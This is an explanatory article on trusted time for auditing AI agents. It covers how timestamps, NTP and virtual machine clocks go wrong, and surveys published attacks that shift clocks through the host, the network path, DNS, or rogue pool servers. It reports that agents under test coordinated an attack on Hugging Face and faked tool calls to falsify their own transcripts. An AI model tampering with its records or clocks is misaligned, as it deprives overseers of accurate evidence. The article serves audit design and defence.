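# Trusted time in the monitoring and auditing of AI systems

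## What a timestamp in an AI system's record says

Trusted time is a time value that a particular party can rely on, given stated assumptions about who may err or lie. The idea comes from computer security and digital forensics, where investigators have long had to work out what happened on a machine from the times in its files. People who oversee AI systems now face the same problem, because AI models can work for days with nobody watching each step, and most of what anyone later learns about that work comes from logs.

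An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or calling web services. A program called the *harness* runs the tool calls, returns the results to the model and usually records the run. This record, the *transcript*, contains the messages, the tool calls, their results and sometimes the model's reasoning. A *monitor* is a person or program that examines an AI system's activity and raises alerts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run.

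Here is an invented line from a transcript:

```
2026-05-12T14:03:07Z  run=0417  step=36  tool=send_email  to=supplier  result=ok
```

The first field is a timestamp, a clock reading attached to a record. The final Z marks it as UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), the international reference for civil time. It is unclear which event happened at 14:03:07. That may be when the model output the request to send the email, or when the harness started the tool, received the "ok" or wrote the line. The supplier's mail server may have accepted the message some seconds later.

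### Event, recording and arrival

A timestamp may refer to when an event happened, when a program recorded it, or when the record reached the store where an auditor finds it. On a single healthy machine, these times may be within a few milliseconds of each other. They differ more when a harness writes its records in batches or a network fault delays them. If a harness writes all its lines at the end of a run and stamps each with the current time, the timestamps are correct recording times but don't show when the events happened. For this reason, compliance guides call for records to be made when the event happens, not reconstructed after the work is complete, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports.

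Some software does record the times separately. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a standard for log records, has one field for the time of the event, measured by the clock at its source, and another for the time at which the collecting system observed it, measured by the collector's clock. The event time is optional because the source may not have supplied one. When a log is converted for a system with room for only one time, OpenTelemetry recommends the event time if there is one and the observation time otherwise. The rule is sensible, but a reader of the converted log can no longer tell which time a line carries. A call to a model can also take minutes, so Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, gives each call a completion time as well as a timestamp (*inspect_ai.event*).

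In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Heinzl and Nissl (2026) surveyed how intrusion-detection software reasons about time. They distinguish a timestamp, which is only a value, from a time model, which fixes what the value means and what anyone may infer from it. On their account, even "event time" is the time a sensor assigned using its own clock. They treat the dates a file system stores with each file as a separate kind of time, since an attacker can rewrite them. The "last modified" date of a transcript file is of this kind.

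### The clock that gives the date and the clock that counts

*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of the security of digital clocks, describes two ways a computer keeps time. A hardware counter counts the cycles of an oscillator, often a quartz crystal, from the moment the machine powers up. System software converts the count into a date and time of day, using the current time from the network. Programs can therefore usually read both a clock that gives the date and a *monotonic clock*, which only measures elapsed time and never runs backwards.

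The two clocks can give different durations if the computer corrects its time while a tool is running. Suppose the harness starts a tool at 14:03:07, the computer then sets the clock that gives the date back by ten seconds, and the tool returns four seconds after it started. That clock puts the finish at 14:03:01, six seconds before the start, while the monotonic clock correctly measures four seconds. But a monotonic reading, such as 8,411 seconds since power-up, doesn't give the date, and it can't be compared directly with another machine's reading because that machine's counter started at a different moment.

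Nasrullah and Anwar name four properties of an ideal clock: it always moves forward, it runs at a constant rate, its rate matches that of a reference clock, and it counts from the same starting date as the reference. A clock needs the first three to measure a duration and all four to give the date.

Real clocks fall short of this. A clock's *offset* is the difference between its reading and the reference time at one moment, and its *drift* is the rate at which it gains or loses time against the reference. The *uncertainty interval* of a timestamp runs from the earliest to the latest true time consistent with it. The invented line does not include this interval. If a harness drops fractions of a second, the interval is one second long even with a perfect clock.

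### Four questions

An examiner may use a record to determine when something happened, in what order events happened, how long something took, or whether something existed by a certain date. A good timestamp does not necessarily answer all four questions.

If the clock is right and the email and the deletion of a file both carry the timestamp 14:03:07, the examiner knows when each happened to the second but cannot tell which came first. The order is harder to establish when two machines are involved. According to Heinzl and Nissl, if only the error bounds on the clocks are known, comparing two timestamps settles the order only when they differ by more than the sum of the bounds. If each clock may be off by two seconds, the timestamps must be more than four seconds apart.

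A record may show the order of events without any clock. The email was step 36, so it followed step 35. In *Beyond timestamps*, Dreier, Vanini and colleagues (2024) call this implicit timing information, and their examples include line numbers in log files and sequence numbers in databases. Such numbers need not show the date or how much time passed between two events, so steps 35 and 36 could be a second or a day apart.

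A monotonic clock measures elapsed time. If it shows that the email tool ran for four seconds, an auditor cannot determine from that reading when the email was sent, or whether it was sent before or after another agent's action on another machine.

The question of whether something existed by a given date comes up more with documents than with single actions. Suppose a developer says that it finished a safety evaluation before it released a model. It could have sent the report's *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if the report changes, to a *time-stamping authority*, a service that signs the hash together with the time it received it. If the authority signed on 3 June, the report existed by then, though it may have existed for a year already. The signature rules out *backdating*, giving the report a date earlier than when it was written, for any version finished after 3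 June.

*Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) explains how an authority's timestamps put limits on when a document was signed. If the signer includes a timestamp from the authority in the text before signing it, the signature must be later than that timestamp. If the authority then timestamps the signed text, the signature must also be earlier than the second timestamp, so the two bracket the moment of signing. NIST, the US standards agency that published this guidance, has proposed withdrawing it in favour of newer standards from other bodies (NIST, 2025), but this does not affect the reasoning about the bounds.

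### Trusted by whom, and against whom

Barker defines a trusted timestamp as one signed by a trusted timestamp authority, and the authority as an entity trusted to provide accurate time. These definitions shift the trust from the timestamp to the authority without specifying what that trust consists of. For oversight, it helps to identify who might cause a wrong time, and there are four main candidates.

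Clock errors in a faulty machine are accidental. The clock drifts or the battery fails, and comparison with a few independent clocks will usually expose the error.

An outside attacker has a motive but also needs a means of attack. Nasrullah and Anwar consider attackers who have physical access to the device, run privileged code on it, or control a network device between it and its time server.

The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, can change a recorded time without an attack because it administers the machine, the clock and the log. If it is under examination, it may also have reasons to prefer one date to another. Fetching the time from a different device does not help if the operator controls that device too. Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Was the clock correct?* that a laptop taking its time from a criminal suspect's own phone has an external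 source of time, but not one an investigator can trust.

The last candidate is the AI system itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked tool calls. All the successful fakes that METR found were small tests. The technique made an agent appear to run one command when it had run another, so the case is evidence that agents will tamper with a record, but weaker evidence that they would change the times in it.

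A timestamp can be protected against one of these parties but not another. A server that checks its clock against several good sources is fairly safe from faults, but those checks don't protect against an operator who can change the clock or edit the log. A signed time from an outside authority protects against both the operator and the agent, if the authority is competent and does not collude with them.

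### The argument for time from elsewhere

The case for trusted time in the oversight of AI systems can be set out in four premises:

1. Some findings of oversight depend on when, or in what order, things happened.
2. Those findings rest on timestamps.
3. A party under examination often wrote the timestamps.
4. That party could have got them wrong, by accident or on purpose, by enough to change the finding.

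If all four hold, such findings need time from elsewhere, that is, from a clock or a record outside the examined party's control.

Vanini and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a hypothetical murder by cyanide. Police find a search for the poison's effects on a suspect's computer. The search is incriminating if it came before the body was found, but if it came after the death was reported, the suspect may only have been curious about the news. A similar problem arises when an AI agent deletes a backup at about the same time as an instruction to keep it arrives.

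The second premise describes ordinary practice in computer security. In an example from Heinzl and Nissl, an attacker reads a password or similar credential on one computer, and someone uses it to log in to another. The claim that the theft came first depends on both computers' clocks. Their survey covers current detectors that trace which program touched which file, and none has a stated bound on clock error. They also audited 38 papers on such detectors. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the captured or stored evidence, or declared tampering with it out of scope.

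Whether the third premise holds depends on who is under examination. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that in each one, only the harness writes the record. Inspect, too, by default saves its logs in a folder under the directory from which someone started the run, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The operator runs the harness, so the premise holds as it stands when the operator is under examination. When the agent is under examination, the premise holds only if the agent can reach the harness, its files or its clock, and good isolation may prevent that.

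On the fourth premise, Barker writes that a signer's own statement of the time of signing gives no assurance unless there is reason to trust the accuracy of that time. The amount of error that would change a finding varies from case to case. Vanini and colleagues recount, from press reports, the trial of Richard Dabate, whom a US jury convicted in 2022 of murdering his wife. Dabate said that an intruder had killed her at about 9:05, but her fitness tracker had recorded movement until 10:05. The defence questioned the tracker's clock. An error of a minute would have made no difference to either side, and the prosecution's expert said that an error of an hour was very unlikely.

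"Elsewhere" can mean a *time anchor*, an event in the record whose true time is available from another source, or a *second writer*, a party other than the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. For example, the mail server's log could make the invented email a time anchor.

### Objections

Many findings don't depend on timestamps. The content of a transcript is usually enough to show whether an agent leaked a password or cheated on a test. Dai and colleagues had three AI models read records of coding runs, and the models correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91% of runs, against 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They didn't need to know the date to do this. The objection limits the first premise, probably by a lot, because the remaining findings concern disputes about the order of events, how quickly a monitor reacts, and documents that someone may have backdated.

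Even where order matters, the sequence inside one transcript is often enough. If the harness runs one call at a time and records each as it happens, the lines are in the order of the events even if the clock is wrong. Heinzl and Nissl likewise note that a fixed offset between machines preserves the order on each machine, provided that its clock never runs backwards and there is a rule for ties. This limits the second premise, since such findings do not depend on timestamps. The third premise still applies, because the harness writes the sequence as well. Dreier and colleagues consider implicit timing information harder to tamper with than timestamps because it is often a mere by-product of how software works, but that reason does not cover step numbers, which a harness writes on purpose. The sequence inside a transcript is also not enough when a question spans two records. METR found messages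 from the July agents on two message boards, and could not say whether certain messages on the older board came before or after the main board was set up.

A third objection is that errors of a few seconds rarely matter. Vanini and colleagues accept such errors in their own work, which mostly concerns what human users did, though they grant that seconds may matter in some cases. METR recounts most of the July attack in hours. The objection applies to the fourth premise, but only for honest errors, because someone who falsifies a time can change it by any amount. Agents also act faster than people. In the first three hours of the main message board, METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents, or one every nine seconds on average. An offset of ten seconds between two agents' clocks could therefore reverse the apparent order of neighbouring messages. This would matter for establishing which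 agent first proposed an idea, though not for establishing whether the attack took place.

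## How computers agree on the time and how wrong they can be

Computer clocks drift because no oscillator runs at exactly its intended frequency. Temperature, ageing and small differences in manufacture change the rate of a quartz crystal by some parts per million (ppm), where 1 ppm is a microsecond gained or lost every second. UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock*, a specification for clocks in virtual machines, puts the tolerance of a processor's counter at about 50 ppm in either direction. Over a day of 86,400 seconds, that comes to

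86,400 s × 0.000050 = 4.32 s

if nothing corrects the clock. Two machines at opposite ends of the tolerance would move apart by 8.64 seconds a day.

Good hardware keeps better time. *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes a test in which the software company Prisma kept a machine in its hosting service awake for about six hours and sampled its clock every five minutes. The clock drifted by 13.75 milliseconds an hour (3.82 ppm), which adds up to a second in about 73 hours. Orlenko expects clocks in consumer hardware to drift roughly ten times as fast.

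A computer has to keep checking its clock against an outside reference because the rate at which the clock drifts changes as the machine warms and cools. If the rate were constant, software could measure it once and correct for it.

### How NTP passes the time down

Computers usually set their clocks over a network using the *Network Time Protocol* (NTP). The standard, *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), arranges servers in numbered levels called strata. Servers at stratum 1 take the time directly from a reference such as a GPS receiver. Those at stratum 2 take it from stratum 1, and so on down to the clients, which receive the time but do not pass it on. Each server also reports the delay and possible error accumulated between it and the reference, so a client can work out how far to rely on the time it receives.

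A client asks for the time by sending a short message, and the exchange produces four timestamps. Suppose they are, in seconds:

| Timestamp | Event | Whose clock | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Request leaves the client | Client | 100.000 |
| T2 | Request reaches the server | Server | 100.090 |
| T3 | Reply leaves the server | Server | 100.091 |
| T4 | Reply reaches the client | Client | 100.061 |

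The reply seems to arrive before it was sent because the two clocks disagree. The client calculates:

- Offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2 = (0.090 + 0.030) / 2 = 0.060 s
- Round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2) = 0.061 − 0.001 = 0.060 s

The server's clock is therefore about 60 ms ahead of the client's, and the messages spent 60 ms on the network in total. The offset formula assumes that the request and the reply took equally long (APNIC, *Securing NTP*, 2026), which here means 30 ms each.

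Nothing in the exchange can confirm this assumption. T2 − T1 is the true offset plus the outward delay, and T4 − T3 is the return delay minus the true offset. That gives the client two measurements from which to find three unknowns. All of the following cases produce exactly the four timestamps above:

| True offset | Outward delay | Return delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 60 ms | 0 ms |
| 60 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |
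| 90 ms | 0 ms | 60 ms |

A delay cannot be negative, so the true offset must lie within the range set by the first and last rows, 30 to 90 ms. The largest possible error from unequal delays is half the round-trip delay.

Repeating the exchange helps somewhat. NTP keeps the eight most recent measurements and prefers the one with the shortest delay, because the error is at most half the round trip, or 10 ms for a 20 ms round trip. But if the route out is always longer than the route back, every measurement is wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the error. Someone can cause the same error by deliberately delaying messages in one direction.

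The bound also widens with time, because the client's clock keeps drifting after the exchange. Mills and colleagues allow for 15 ppm of drift, or about 1.3 seconds a day. If the client in the example polls the server again after 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes), its bound will have grown from 30 ms to about 45 ms, plus whatever error the server reported for itself. The allowance is smaller than the hardware's 50 ppm tolerance because NTP is already correcting the clock's rate.

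### Choosing among servers

This arithmetic does not protect a client from a server whose own clock is wrong, so a full NTP client queries several servers and looks for a majority that agree. It gives each server an interval, the measured offset plus or minus the maximum error, and searches for a range where more than half the intervals overlap.

Suppose three servers give offsets of 60 ± 30 ms, 50 ± 20 ms and 400 ± 25 ms. The first two intervals overlap between 30 and 70 ms, but the third runs from 375 to 425 ms and overlaps neither, so the client discards the third server as a "falseticker". It then drops statistical outliers from the rest and averages the remaining offsets, giving more weight to servers with smaller maximum errors. If it finds no majority of servers with overlapping intervals, it does not adjust its clock.

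The method fails if most of the servers are wrong at the same time, and it doesn't help a client that uses only one server. The standard's default minimum is one server, which Mills and colleagues attribute to "historic reasons".

Many computers run a reduced form of NTP that doesn't require them to compare the time from different servers. Konjerla, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Are NTP clients always right?*, tested eight clients for 60 hours each, giving every client three servers. The default clients in Windows, macOS and Ubuntu used the reduced form, and Ubuntu's client sent all 108 of its queries to the same server. Ubuntu was due to replace that client in October 2025 with Chrony, which queries all its servers. An auditor who learns only that a machine "used NTP" therefore doesn't know whether it compared servers.

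How a client corrects its clock also affects the log. Under the standard, the client removes an offset below 125 ms gradually and corrects a larger one in a single jump. According to APNIC, a typical gradual rate is 0.5 ms per second, so correcting the 60 ms in the example would take two minutes. Gradual correction keeps the timestamps in order, while a backward jump may put them out of order. If the offset exceeds 1,000 seconds, the client should stop and report the problem.

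### How accurate the methods are

The *Precision Time Protocol* (PTP) also exchanges timestamped messages, but the network hardware usually takes the timestamps, which removes unpredictable software delays. Suitable network equipment can also measure how long it held each message. Because PTP depends on such equipment, organisations mostly use it within their own networks and not over the internet.

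Cloud companies now offer their customers clocks of this quality. *Set the time reference on your EC2 instance*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives sample readings, some dated May 2026. *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) gives the error bounds that AWS advertises for its more precise service.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
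| NTP over the internet | A few milliseconds typically (APNIC); bounds of ±33 to 90 ms in one machine's list of servers (Levinson and Ridoux) |
| NTP on a local network | Under 1 ms (APNIC) |
| AWS, ordinary NTP source | ±0.29 to 0.40 ms in sample readings |
| AWS, enhanced NTP source | ±0.09 ms in a sample reading; bound of about 0.08 ms advertised |
| AWS, PTP hardware clock | ±0.005 ms in a sample reading; bound of about 0.02 ms advertised |

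For NTP over the internet, "a few milliseconds" is the error that users usually see, while the ±33 to 90 ms that Levinson and Ridoux show in a post on AWS's blog is the largest possible error given the delays. The typical figure is good enough for knowing roughly when an email went out, but the larger figure is safer in a dispute over which of two events came first.

The smallest figure in the table, ±0.005 ms, comes almost entirely from an assumed delay. AWS instructs users to set this delay to 0.010 ms for the hardware clock, and half of it goes into the figure. The 0.02 ms bound inside the virtual machine is probably a better guide to what a harness would get.

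AWS can also timestamp each incoming network packet before any software handles it (*Amazon Time Sync Service now supports Nanosecond Hardware Packet Timestamps*, 2025). These timestamps show the order in which packets reached one machine, but not the order in which different machines sent them. Although they are given in nanoseconds, the clock behind them is accurate only to microseconds.

Agent transcripts often can't benefit fully from such precision, because the harness may record an event several milliseconds after it happens.

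### Leap seconds

UTC follows atomic clocks, whereas the Earth's rotation is slightly irregular. To keep UTC within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the Earth's rotation, timekeepers have added 27 *leap seconds* since 1972, most recently on 31 December 2016. Each leap second made the last minute of the day 61 seconds long.

Many computers cannot represent a leap second, so they repeat the second before it. An event stamped 23:59:59.9 may then happen 0.3 seconds before one stamped 23:59:59.2, and a log sorted by timestamp will show them in the wrong order. For this reason, the UAPI Group advises against using UTC inside its clock device and recommends International Atomic Time, which has no leap seconds.

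Some services instead *smear* the leap second, running their clocks slightly slow for hours to absorb it. This avoids the repeated second, but during the smear these clocks differ from unsmeared ones by up to half a second or a full second, depending on the method. AWS's *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance* describes a service that smears, so timestamps in an AWS log could differ by that much from those in a log kept elsewhere.

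The General Conference on Weights and Measures resolved on 15 October 2026 to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027, as 罗 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. UTC may then differ by up to an hour from time based on the Earth's rotation, though a gap that large should take centuries to build up. The last leap second was in 2016, before today's AI agents existed, so leap seconds matter mainly to people who work with older logs.

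### Paused machines and restored snapshots

Pauses are a more likely source of error in an agent's log. Agents often run in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares a physical computer, called the host. The host can pause the virtual machine, or save its whole state as a *snapshot* and restore it later. Prisma, for example, suspends idle machines and restores them within milliseconds when traffic returns. The virtual machine's clock may then resume from the time of the pause and stay behind until something corrects it.

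Here is an invented case in which a host pauses a machine for 20 minutes, just after step 40:

```
step   true time   logged time
40     14:10:00    14:10:00
41     14:30:02    14:10:02
42     14:30:09    14:30:09
```

The 20-minute pause fell between steps 40 and 41, but the clock was corrected between steps 41 and 42, so an auditor who sees only the logged times would place the pause there. If step 41 sent an email, the email's logged time is 20 minutes too early. A monotonic clock does not necessarily help, because it may leave out the pause.

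A virtual machine's clock can be wrong after the machine has been suspended. In *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a discussion on the hosting company Fly.io's service, one customer reported that signature checks failed on every request until the clock had resynchronised. Developers of the virtualisation software Proxmox discussed a fix for stale clocks in June 2026. Even taking a snapshot of a running machine can make its clock wrong (Proxmox, 2026).

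Two copies restored from the same snapshot start with the same memory and step counter, and possibly the same clock reading, so the two runs may produce log lines with identical times and step numbers. If the snapshot includes the disk, restoring it also returns any log stored there to its earlier state.

Hosts may also move a running virtual machine to other hardware, which is called *live migration*. The counter that drives the clock can then go from 50 ppm slow to 50 ppm fast, according to QEMU's *hw/acpi*. This 100 ppm change far exceeds the 15 ppm that NTP allows for, so the error bound no longer holds until the clock synchronises again.

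The UAPI Group's specification lets the host signal these events to the virtual machine. One value changes when the hardware counter may have been disrupted, as in a live migration, and another changes when someone restores or clones the machine. An ordinary pause does not change the second value and may not change the first. According to Orlenko, software support was still partial in June 2026. Neither value appears in a transcript unless a program writes it there.

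### Clocks that report an interval

Most software receives the time as a single value, with no indication of how wrong it may be. TrueTime, which Google built for its Spanner database, instead returns the earliest and latest possible times. The true time is guaranteed to lie between them as long as the system's assumptions about its clocks hold.

Google's data centres take the time from both GPS receivers and atomic clocks, because the two fail in different ways. In 2013, each machine checked its clock every 30 seconds and assumed that it might drift by up to 200 ppm between checks, four times the usual hardware tolerance. Drift could therefore contribute as much as 6 ms of uncertainty by the next check, and communication contributed about 1 ms, so the half-width of the interval, written ε, rose from about 1 ms to 7 ms between checks and fell back at each one. Google removed machines whose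 clocks drifted faster than the assumed limit, since one such clock would break the guarantee.

Spanner uses these intervals to give database changes timestamps in the right order, even when different machines make them. Suppose ε is 4 ms and a machine's clock reads 10.000 s, so that the true time is between 9.996 and 10.004 s:

1. The machine gives the change the latest possible time, 10.004 s, as its timestamp.
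2. It waits until even the earliest possible time is past 10.004 s. That happens when its clock reads just over 10.008 s, so the wait is about 8 ms, or 2ε.
3. It then makes the change visible.

By the time anyone can see the change, its timestamp is definitely in the past. Any change that starts afterwards gets a timestamp no earlier than its true start time, and therefore later than the first change's timestamp. This method delays every change briefly, and the delay grows with the uncertainty of the clocks.

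AWS's *ClockBound* provides time intervals to any program running on AWS machines. For NTP, it calculates the error bound as the size of the remaining offset, plus the accumulated clock error (*root dispersion*), plus half the accumulated network delay (*root delay*). In one of AWS's sample readings from May 2026, the sum is 0.002 + 0.225 + 0.181 = 0.408 ms.

An auditor can't apply Google's waiting rule to a finished log, because the system has to wait when it makes the record. But intervals still help the auditor decide which conclusions about the order of events the log supports.

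### Two logs and one question of order

Suppose an agent's harness records that the agent deleted a backup at 0.100 s past a certain minute. A server on another machine records that a user's instruction to keep the backup arrived at 0.180 s. Each timestamp may be off by 50 ms in either direction:

| Event | Timestamp | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.100 s | 0.050 s | 0.150 s |
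| Instruction | 0.180 s | 0.130 s | 0.230 s |

The intervals overlap between 0.130 and 0.150 s. The instruction could have arrived at 0.135 s and the deletion could have followed at 0.145 s, so the timestamps don't establish which came first. The timestamps are 80 ms apart, less than the 100 ms sum of the two bounds. If each bound were 20 ms, the deletion would have happened by 0.120 s and the instruction would have arrived no earlier than 0.160 s, so the deletion would certainly have come first.

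An error bound of ±50 ms doesn't show that the deletion probably came first. The chance of the reverse order would be only 2% if the two errors were independent and every value within the bound were equally likely, but the bound doesn't justify either assumption. Unequal network delays can keep a clock wrong in the same direction for weeks, and an 80 ms disagreement between two clocks would then affect every comparison between their logs.

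Adding the two error bounds can also overstate the uncertainty about which event came first. If both machines take their time from the same server and that server is wrong, its error shifts both timestamps equally and does not change their order. To allow for this, an auditor must know where each machine got its time, but a timestamp alone includes neither its source nor the size of its error. Without both machines' synchronisation records, the auditor cannot justify using ±50 ms rather than ±20 ms, and so cannot tell whether an 80 ms gap is enough to establish the order.

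## Published attacks on clocks

An attacker's options for tampering with a clock depend mainly on what the attacker controls: the machine that keeps the clock, the network path to its time server, the name lookup that finds the server, or the server itself. Nasrullah and Anwar sort the effects into three kinds. The clock may jump forwards or backwards, it may run fast or slow so that its error grows, or its readings may become less certain, for example good only to a second instead of a millisecond. They count a freeze, which holds the clock at one moment, as a jump.

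| Attacker controls | What the attacker must already have | What can happen to the clock | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Administrator rights, control of the host, or physical access | Any of these effects | Few privileges, and a clock or record outside the machine |
| The network path | A device that the time messages pass through | Any of these effects if messages lack authentication; otherwise mostly small shifts and greater uncertainty | Authentication against forgery, several paths against delay |
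| Name lookup | A way to plant false server addresses | Whatever a dishonest time server can do | Signed lookups, or fixed server addresses |
| A time server | A server that clients already use, or a new one that they will accept | A jump or a slow shift | Comparison of several independent servers |

### Control of the machine

Software with administrator rights can set the clock through the same interface that an NTP client uses to correct it. Nasrullah and Anwar therefore treat any flaw that gives an attacker those rights as a possible route to the clock. They list 1,198 flaws found in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. The figures give an idea of how often the opportunity arises, but they aren't evidence that anyone used it against a clock.

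In the cloud, the host supplies each virtual machine with its counter and timer, so an attacker who takes over the host can shift or slow the virtual machine's clock with no warning inside the virtual machine. An attacker with physical access may not need software, because a laser aimed at a quartz crystal changes its frequency. Nasrullah and Anwar argue that an insider could use this method to sabotage industrial equipment without leaving digital traces.

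An AI agent, unlike its operator, is in this position only if it has administrator rights or finds a flaw that provides them.

Hardware gives partial protection. Many processors have a fixed-rate counter that the operating system cannot overwrite. But virtual machine support adds an offset to the counter, and privileged software can change that offset. Some processors also have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose code and data the operating system cannot read or alter. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, the trusted clocks that researchers have designed for these areas lack secure synchronisation, so they don't solve the problem of getting the right time in the first place.

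### Control of the network path

In 2015, NTP clients and servers rarely authenticated their messages. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker on the path between a client and its server could shift the client's clock by hours or even years. The attack exploited how clients behave when they start up, which such an attacker can easily recognise.

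Malhotra and colleagues also described attacks from anywhere on the internet. In one, a few forged messages made a client stop asking its servers for the time, so its clock drifted. They estimated that a single machine could have done this to most NTP clients on the internet. Another attack could change the time, but only under unusual network conditions that potentially applied to just 0.0008% of NTP servers.

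Red Hat, Cisco and the main NTP developers quickly released patches against the easily forged messages. Attackers could still silence a client with more effort, and Malhotra and colleagues recommended countermeasures. NTP has had a modern authentication standard, NTS, since 2020, but individual clients still have problems. *Back To The Future* (Konjerla, 2025) tested eight clients against attackers and dishonest public servers, and found that the macOS client was vulnerable to time shifting.

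Authentication stops an attacker from changing a message but not from delaying it. If an attacker delays every reply by two seconds, NTP's offset formula counts half of that delay as clock offset, and the client sets its clock one second slow. The client can detect the longer round trip and limit the damage by rejecting slow replies. Nasrullah and Anwar report a mathematical result that two-way synchronisation can fully prevent such attacks only if the messages take the shortest path, which the internet does not guarantee. Using several paths makes the attack harder unless they all pass through the same device, such as a home router.

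PTP is more precise but has a further weakness. Its authentication does not cover the field where network equipment records how long it held each message, so a compromised device can enter a false figure.

An attacker can also drop the messages altogether. Nasrullah and Anwar say that a cheap quartz clock may then drift by several minutes a day. A 50 ppm tolerance allows only 4.3 seconds a day, so their figure probably applies only to very poor hardware. A sudden loss of contact with the time server is also fairly easy to notice.

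In NTP's broadcast mode, the server announces the time and clients only listen. Malhotra and Goldberg found in *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode* that an attacker on the network path could hold a client at one time indefinitely by replaying earlier announcements, even though those announcements were authentic. Most clients use NTP's two-way exchange instead, so this attack threatens relatively few of them.

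### Control of name lookup

A computer usually finds its time servers by asking the Domain Name System (DNS) for the numerical addresses that belong to their names. If an attacker supplies a false answer, the computer may take its time entirely from the attacker. Comparing several servers doesn't help if their addresses all came from the same false answer.

Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020), in *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time*, showed that an attacker outside the network path could plant false DNS answers about which time servers to use. A client that is starting up has no servers yet, so it uses the ones in the answer. If the client was already running, the attacker also had to make it abandon its existing servers. The attack worked even against Chronos (now Khronos), a client design that checks many servers to withstand some that give the wrong time, because a single false answer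 could fill two thirds of its server list.

DNS answers can carry a signature that exposes forgeries, but Jeitner and colleagues found few signatures in use. None of the 30 name servers for the *NTP Pool*, a large volunteer time service, signed its answers, and 16 of them behaved in the way the attack required. Only 19 to 29% of the web users tested, depending on region, had a lookup service that checked signatures. The researchers planted false answers only for domains they had set up themselves, so the figures measure exposure, not actual victims.

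The 2020 attack depended on DNS replies that the sender had split into pieces. In *RFC 9715* (January 2025), Fujiwara and Vixie recommend that servers keep replies small enough to send whole and that receivers discard split ones. Widely used DNS programs now keep replies small by default and ignore the forged network messages that could cause splitting. These measures make the attack much harder, though the RFC is advice and not a standard. They do not stop an attacker who controls a name server.

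In *DNS configuration tampering on one of our GeoDNS servers*, the NTP Pool's operators report that a volunteer tampered with part of the system that directs clients to time servers. They call this a serious breach of trust, whether or not clients received accurate time. The incident is good evidence that an insider can tamper with this system, but not that anyone's clock was wrong as a result.

### Control of a time server

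*Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) reports that anyone with a working time server can offer it to the NTP Pool, and that registration requires only an email address. *A Devil of a Time* (Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira, 2021) points out that authentication does not protect a client from a server that sends the wrong time, because the message is genuine and comes from the server the client chose.

A dishonest server can move a clock in a series of steps instead of one jump. Perry and colleagues calculated that an attacker who controls enough of a client's servers can shift the clock of a widely used 2020 client by 16 minutes every five minutes. Each step is just under the 1,000 seconds at which a client should stop and report a problem. At that rate, an error of an hour would take about 20 minutes to build up, and an error of a year would take about four months.

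Researchers examined two ways an attacker could gain control of time servers in the NTP pool. The first is to take over existing servers. Many time servers get their own time from other servers, so an attacker who controlled a few tens of influential ones in Europe or the US could shift many clients' clocks by hours. The pool's monitoring would limit the damage by removing the affected servers within about 12 minutes, but many clients keep using a server for tens of minutes or even hours after its removal.

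The second way is to add new servers. By changing a server's settings, an attacker could make the pool send it about a thousand times as many clients as it would by default, or hundreds of thousands an hour. A server that the attacker controls directly can also give the monitors the correct time and everyone else a false one, so it may stay in the pool long enough to shift clocks by weeks or months. Perry and colleagues tested false times only on their own clients. Kwon, Song and colleagues, in *Did the Shark Eat the Watchdog in the NTP Pool?* (2023), studied ways to make the monitoring wrongly remove honest servers, which would leave clients with fewer good ones to compare.

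An honest server that relies on GPS may also receive a false time, because civilian GPS signals lack authentication and an attacker with a stronger transmitter can imitate them.

### How much of the NTP Pool one attacker could capture

Many Linux systems, routers, cameras and other household devices use the NTP Pool by default. In *On Borrowed Time*, Beverly and Rye (2026) measured how many of the pool's servers are independent of one another, and how many servers an attacker would have to add to receive most of a country's requests to the pool.

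Earlier researchers had found the pool's servers by sending it large numbers of DNS queries, which reveal only the servers the pool is currently giving out. Beverly and Rye noticed that the pool's public website numbers its servers in sequence. They wrote a program that went through the numbers, looked for new ones about every 90 minutes, and each day collected every server's public details, such as its quality score and the account that registered it. Between October 2024 and July 2025, they found 15,680 servers, of which 6,242 were active on 10 July 2025. To test the program, they added 16 servers of their own, and it recorded all of them correctly.

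They then grouped servers that might fail together:

| Step | Servers remaining | Share of active servers |
|---|---|---|
| All active servers | 6,242 | 100% |
| Count addresses of the same machine once | 4,752 | 76% |
| Also allow for shared accounts | 3,509 | 56% |
| Also allow for shared networks | 1,227 | 19.7% |

The pool counts each internet address as a server, so one machine can appear several times. Beverly and Rye looked for duplicates by comparing details in the servers' replies, such as when each server had last set its clock. One account had registered more than 340 servers.

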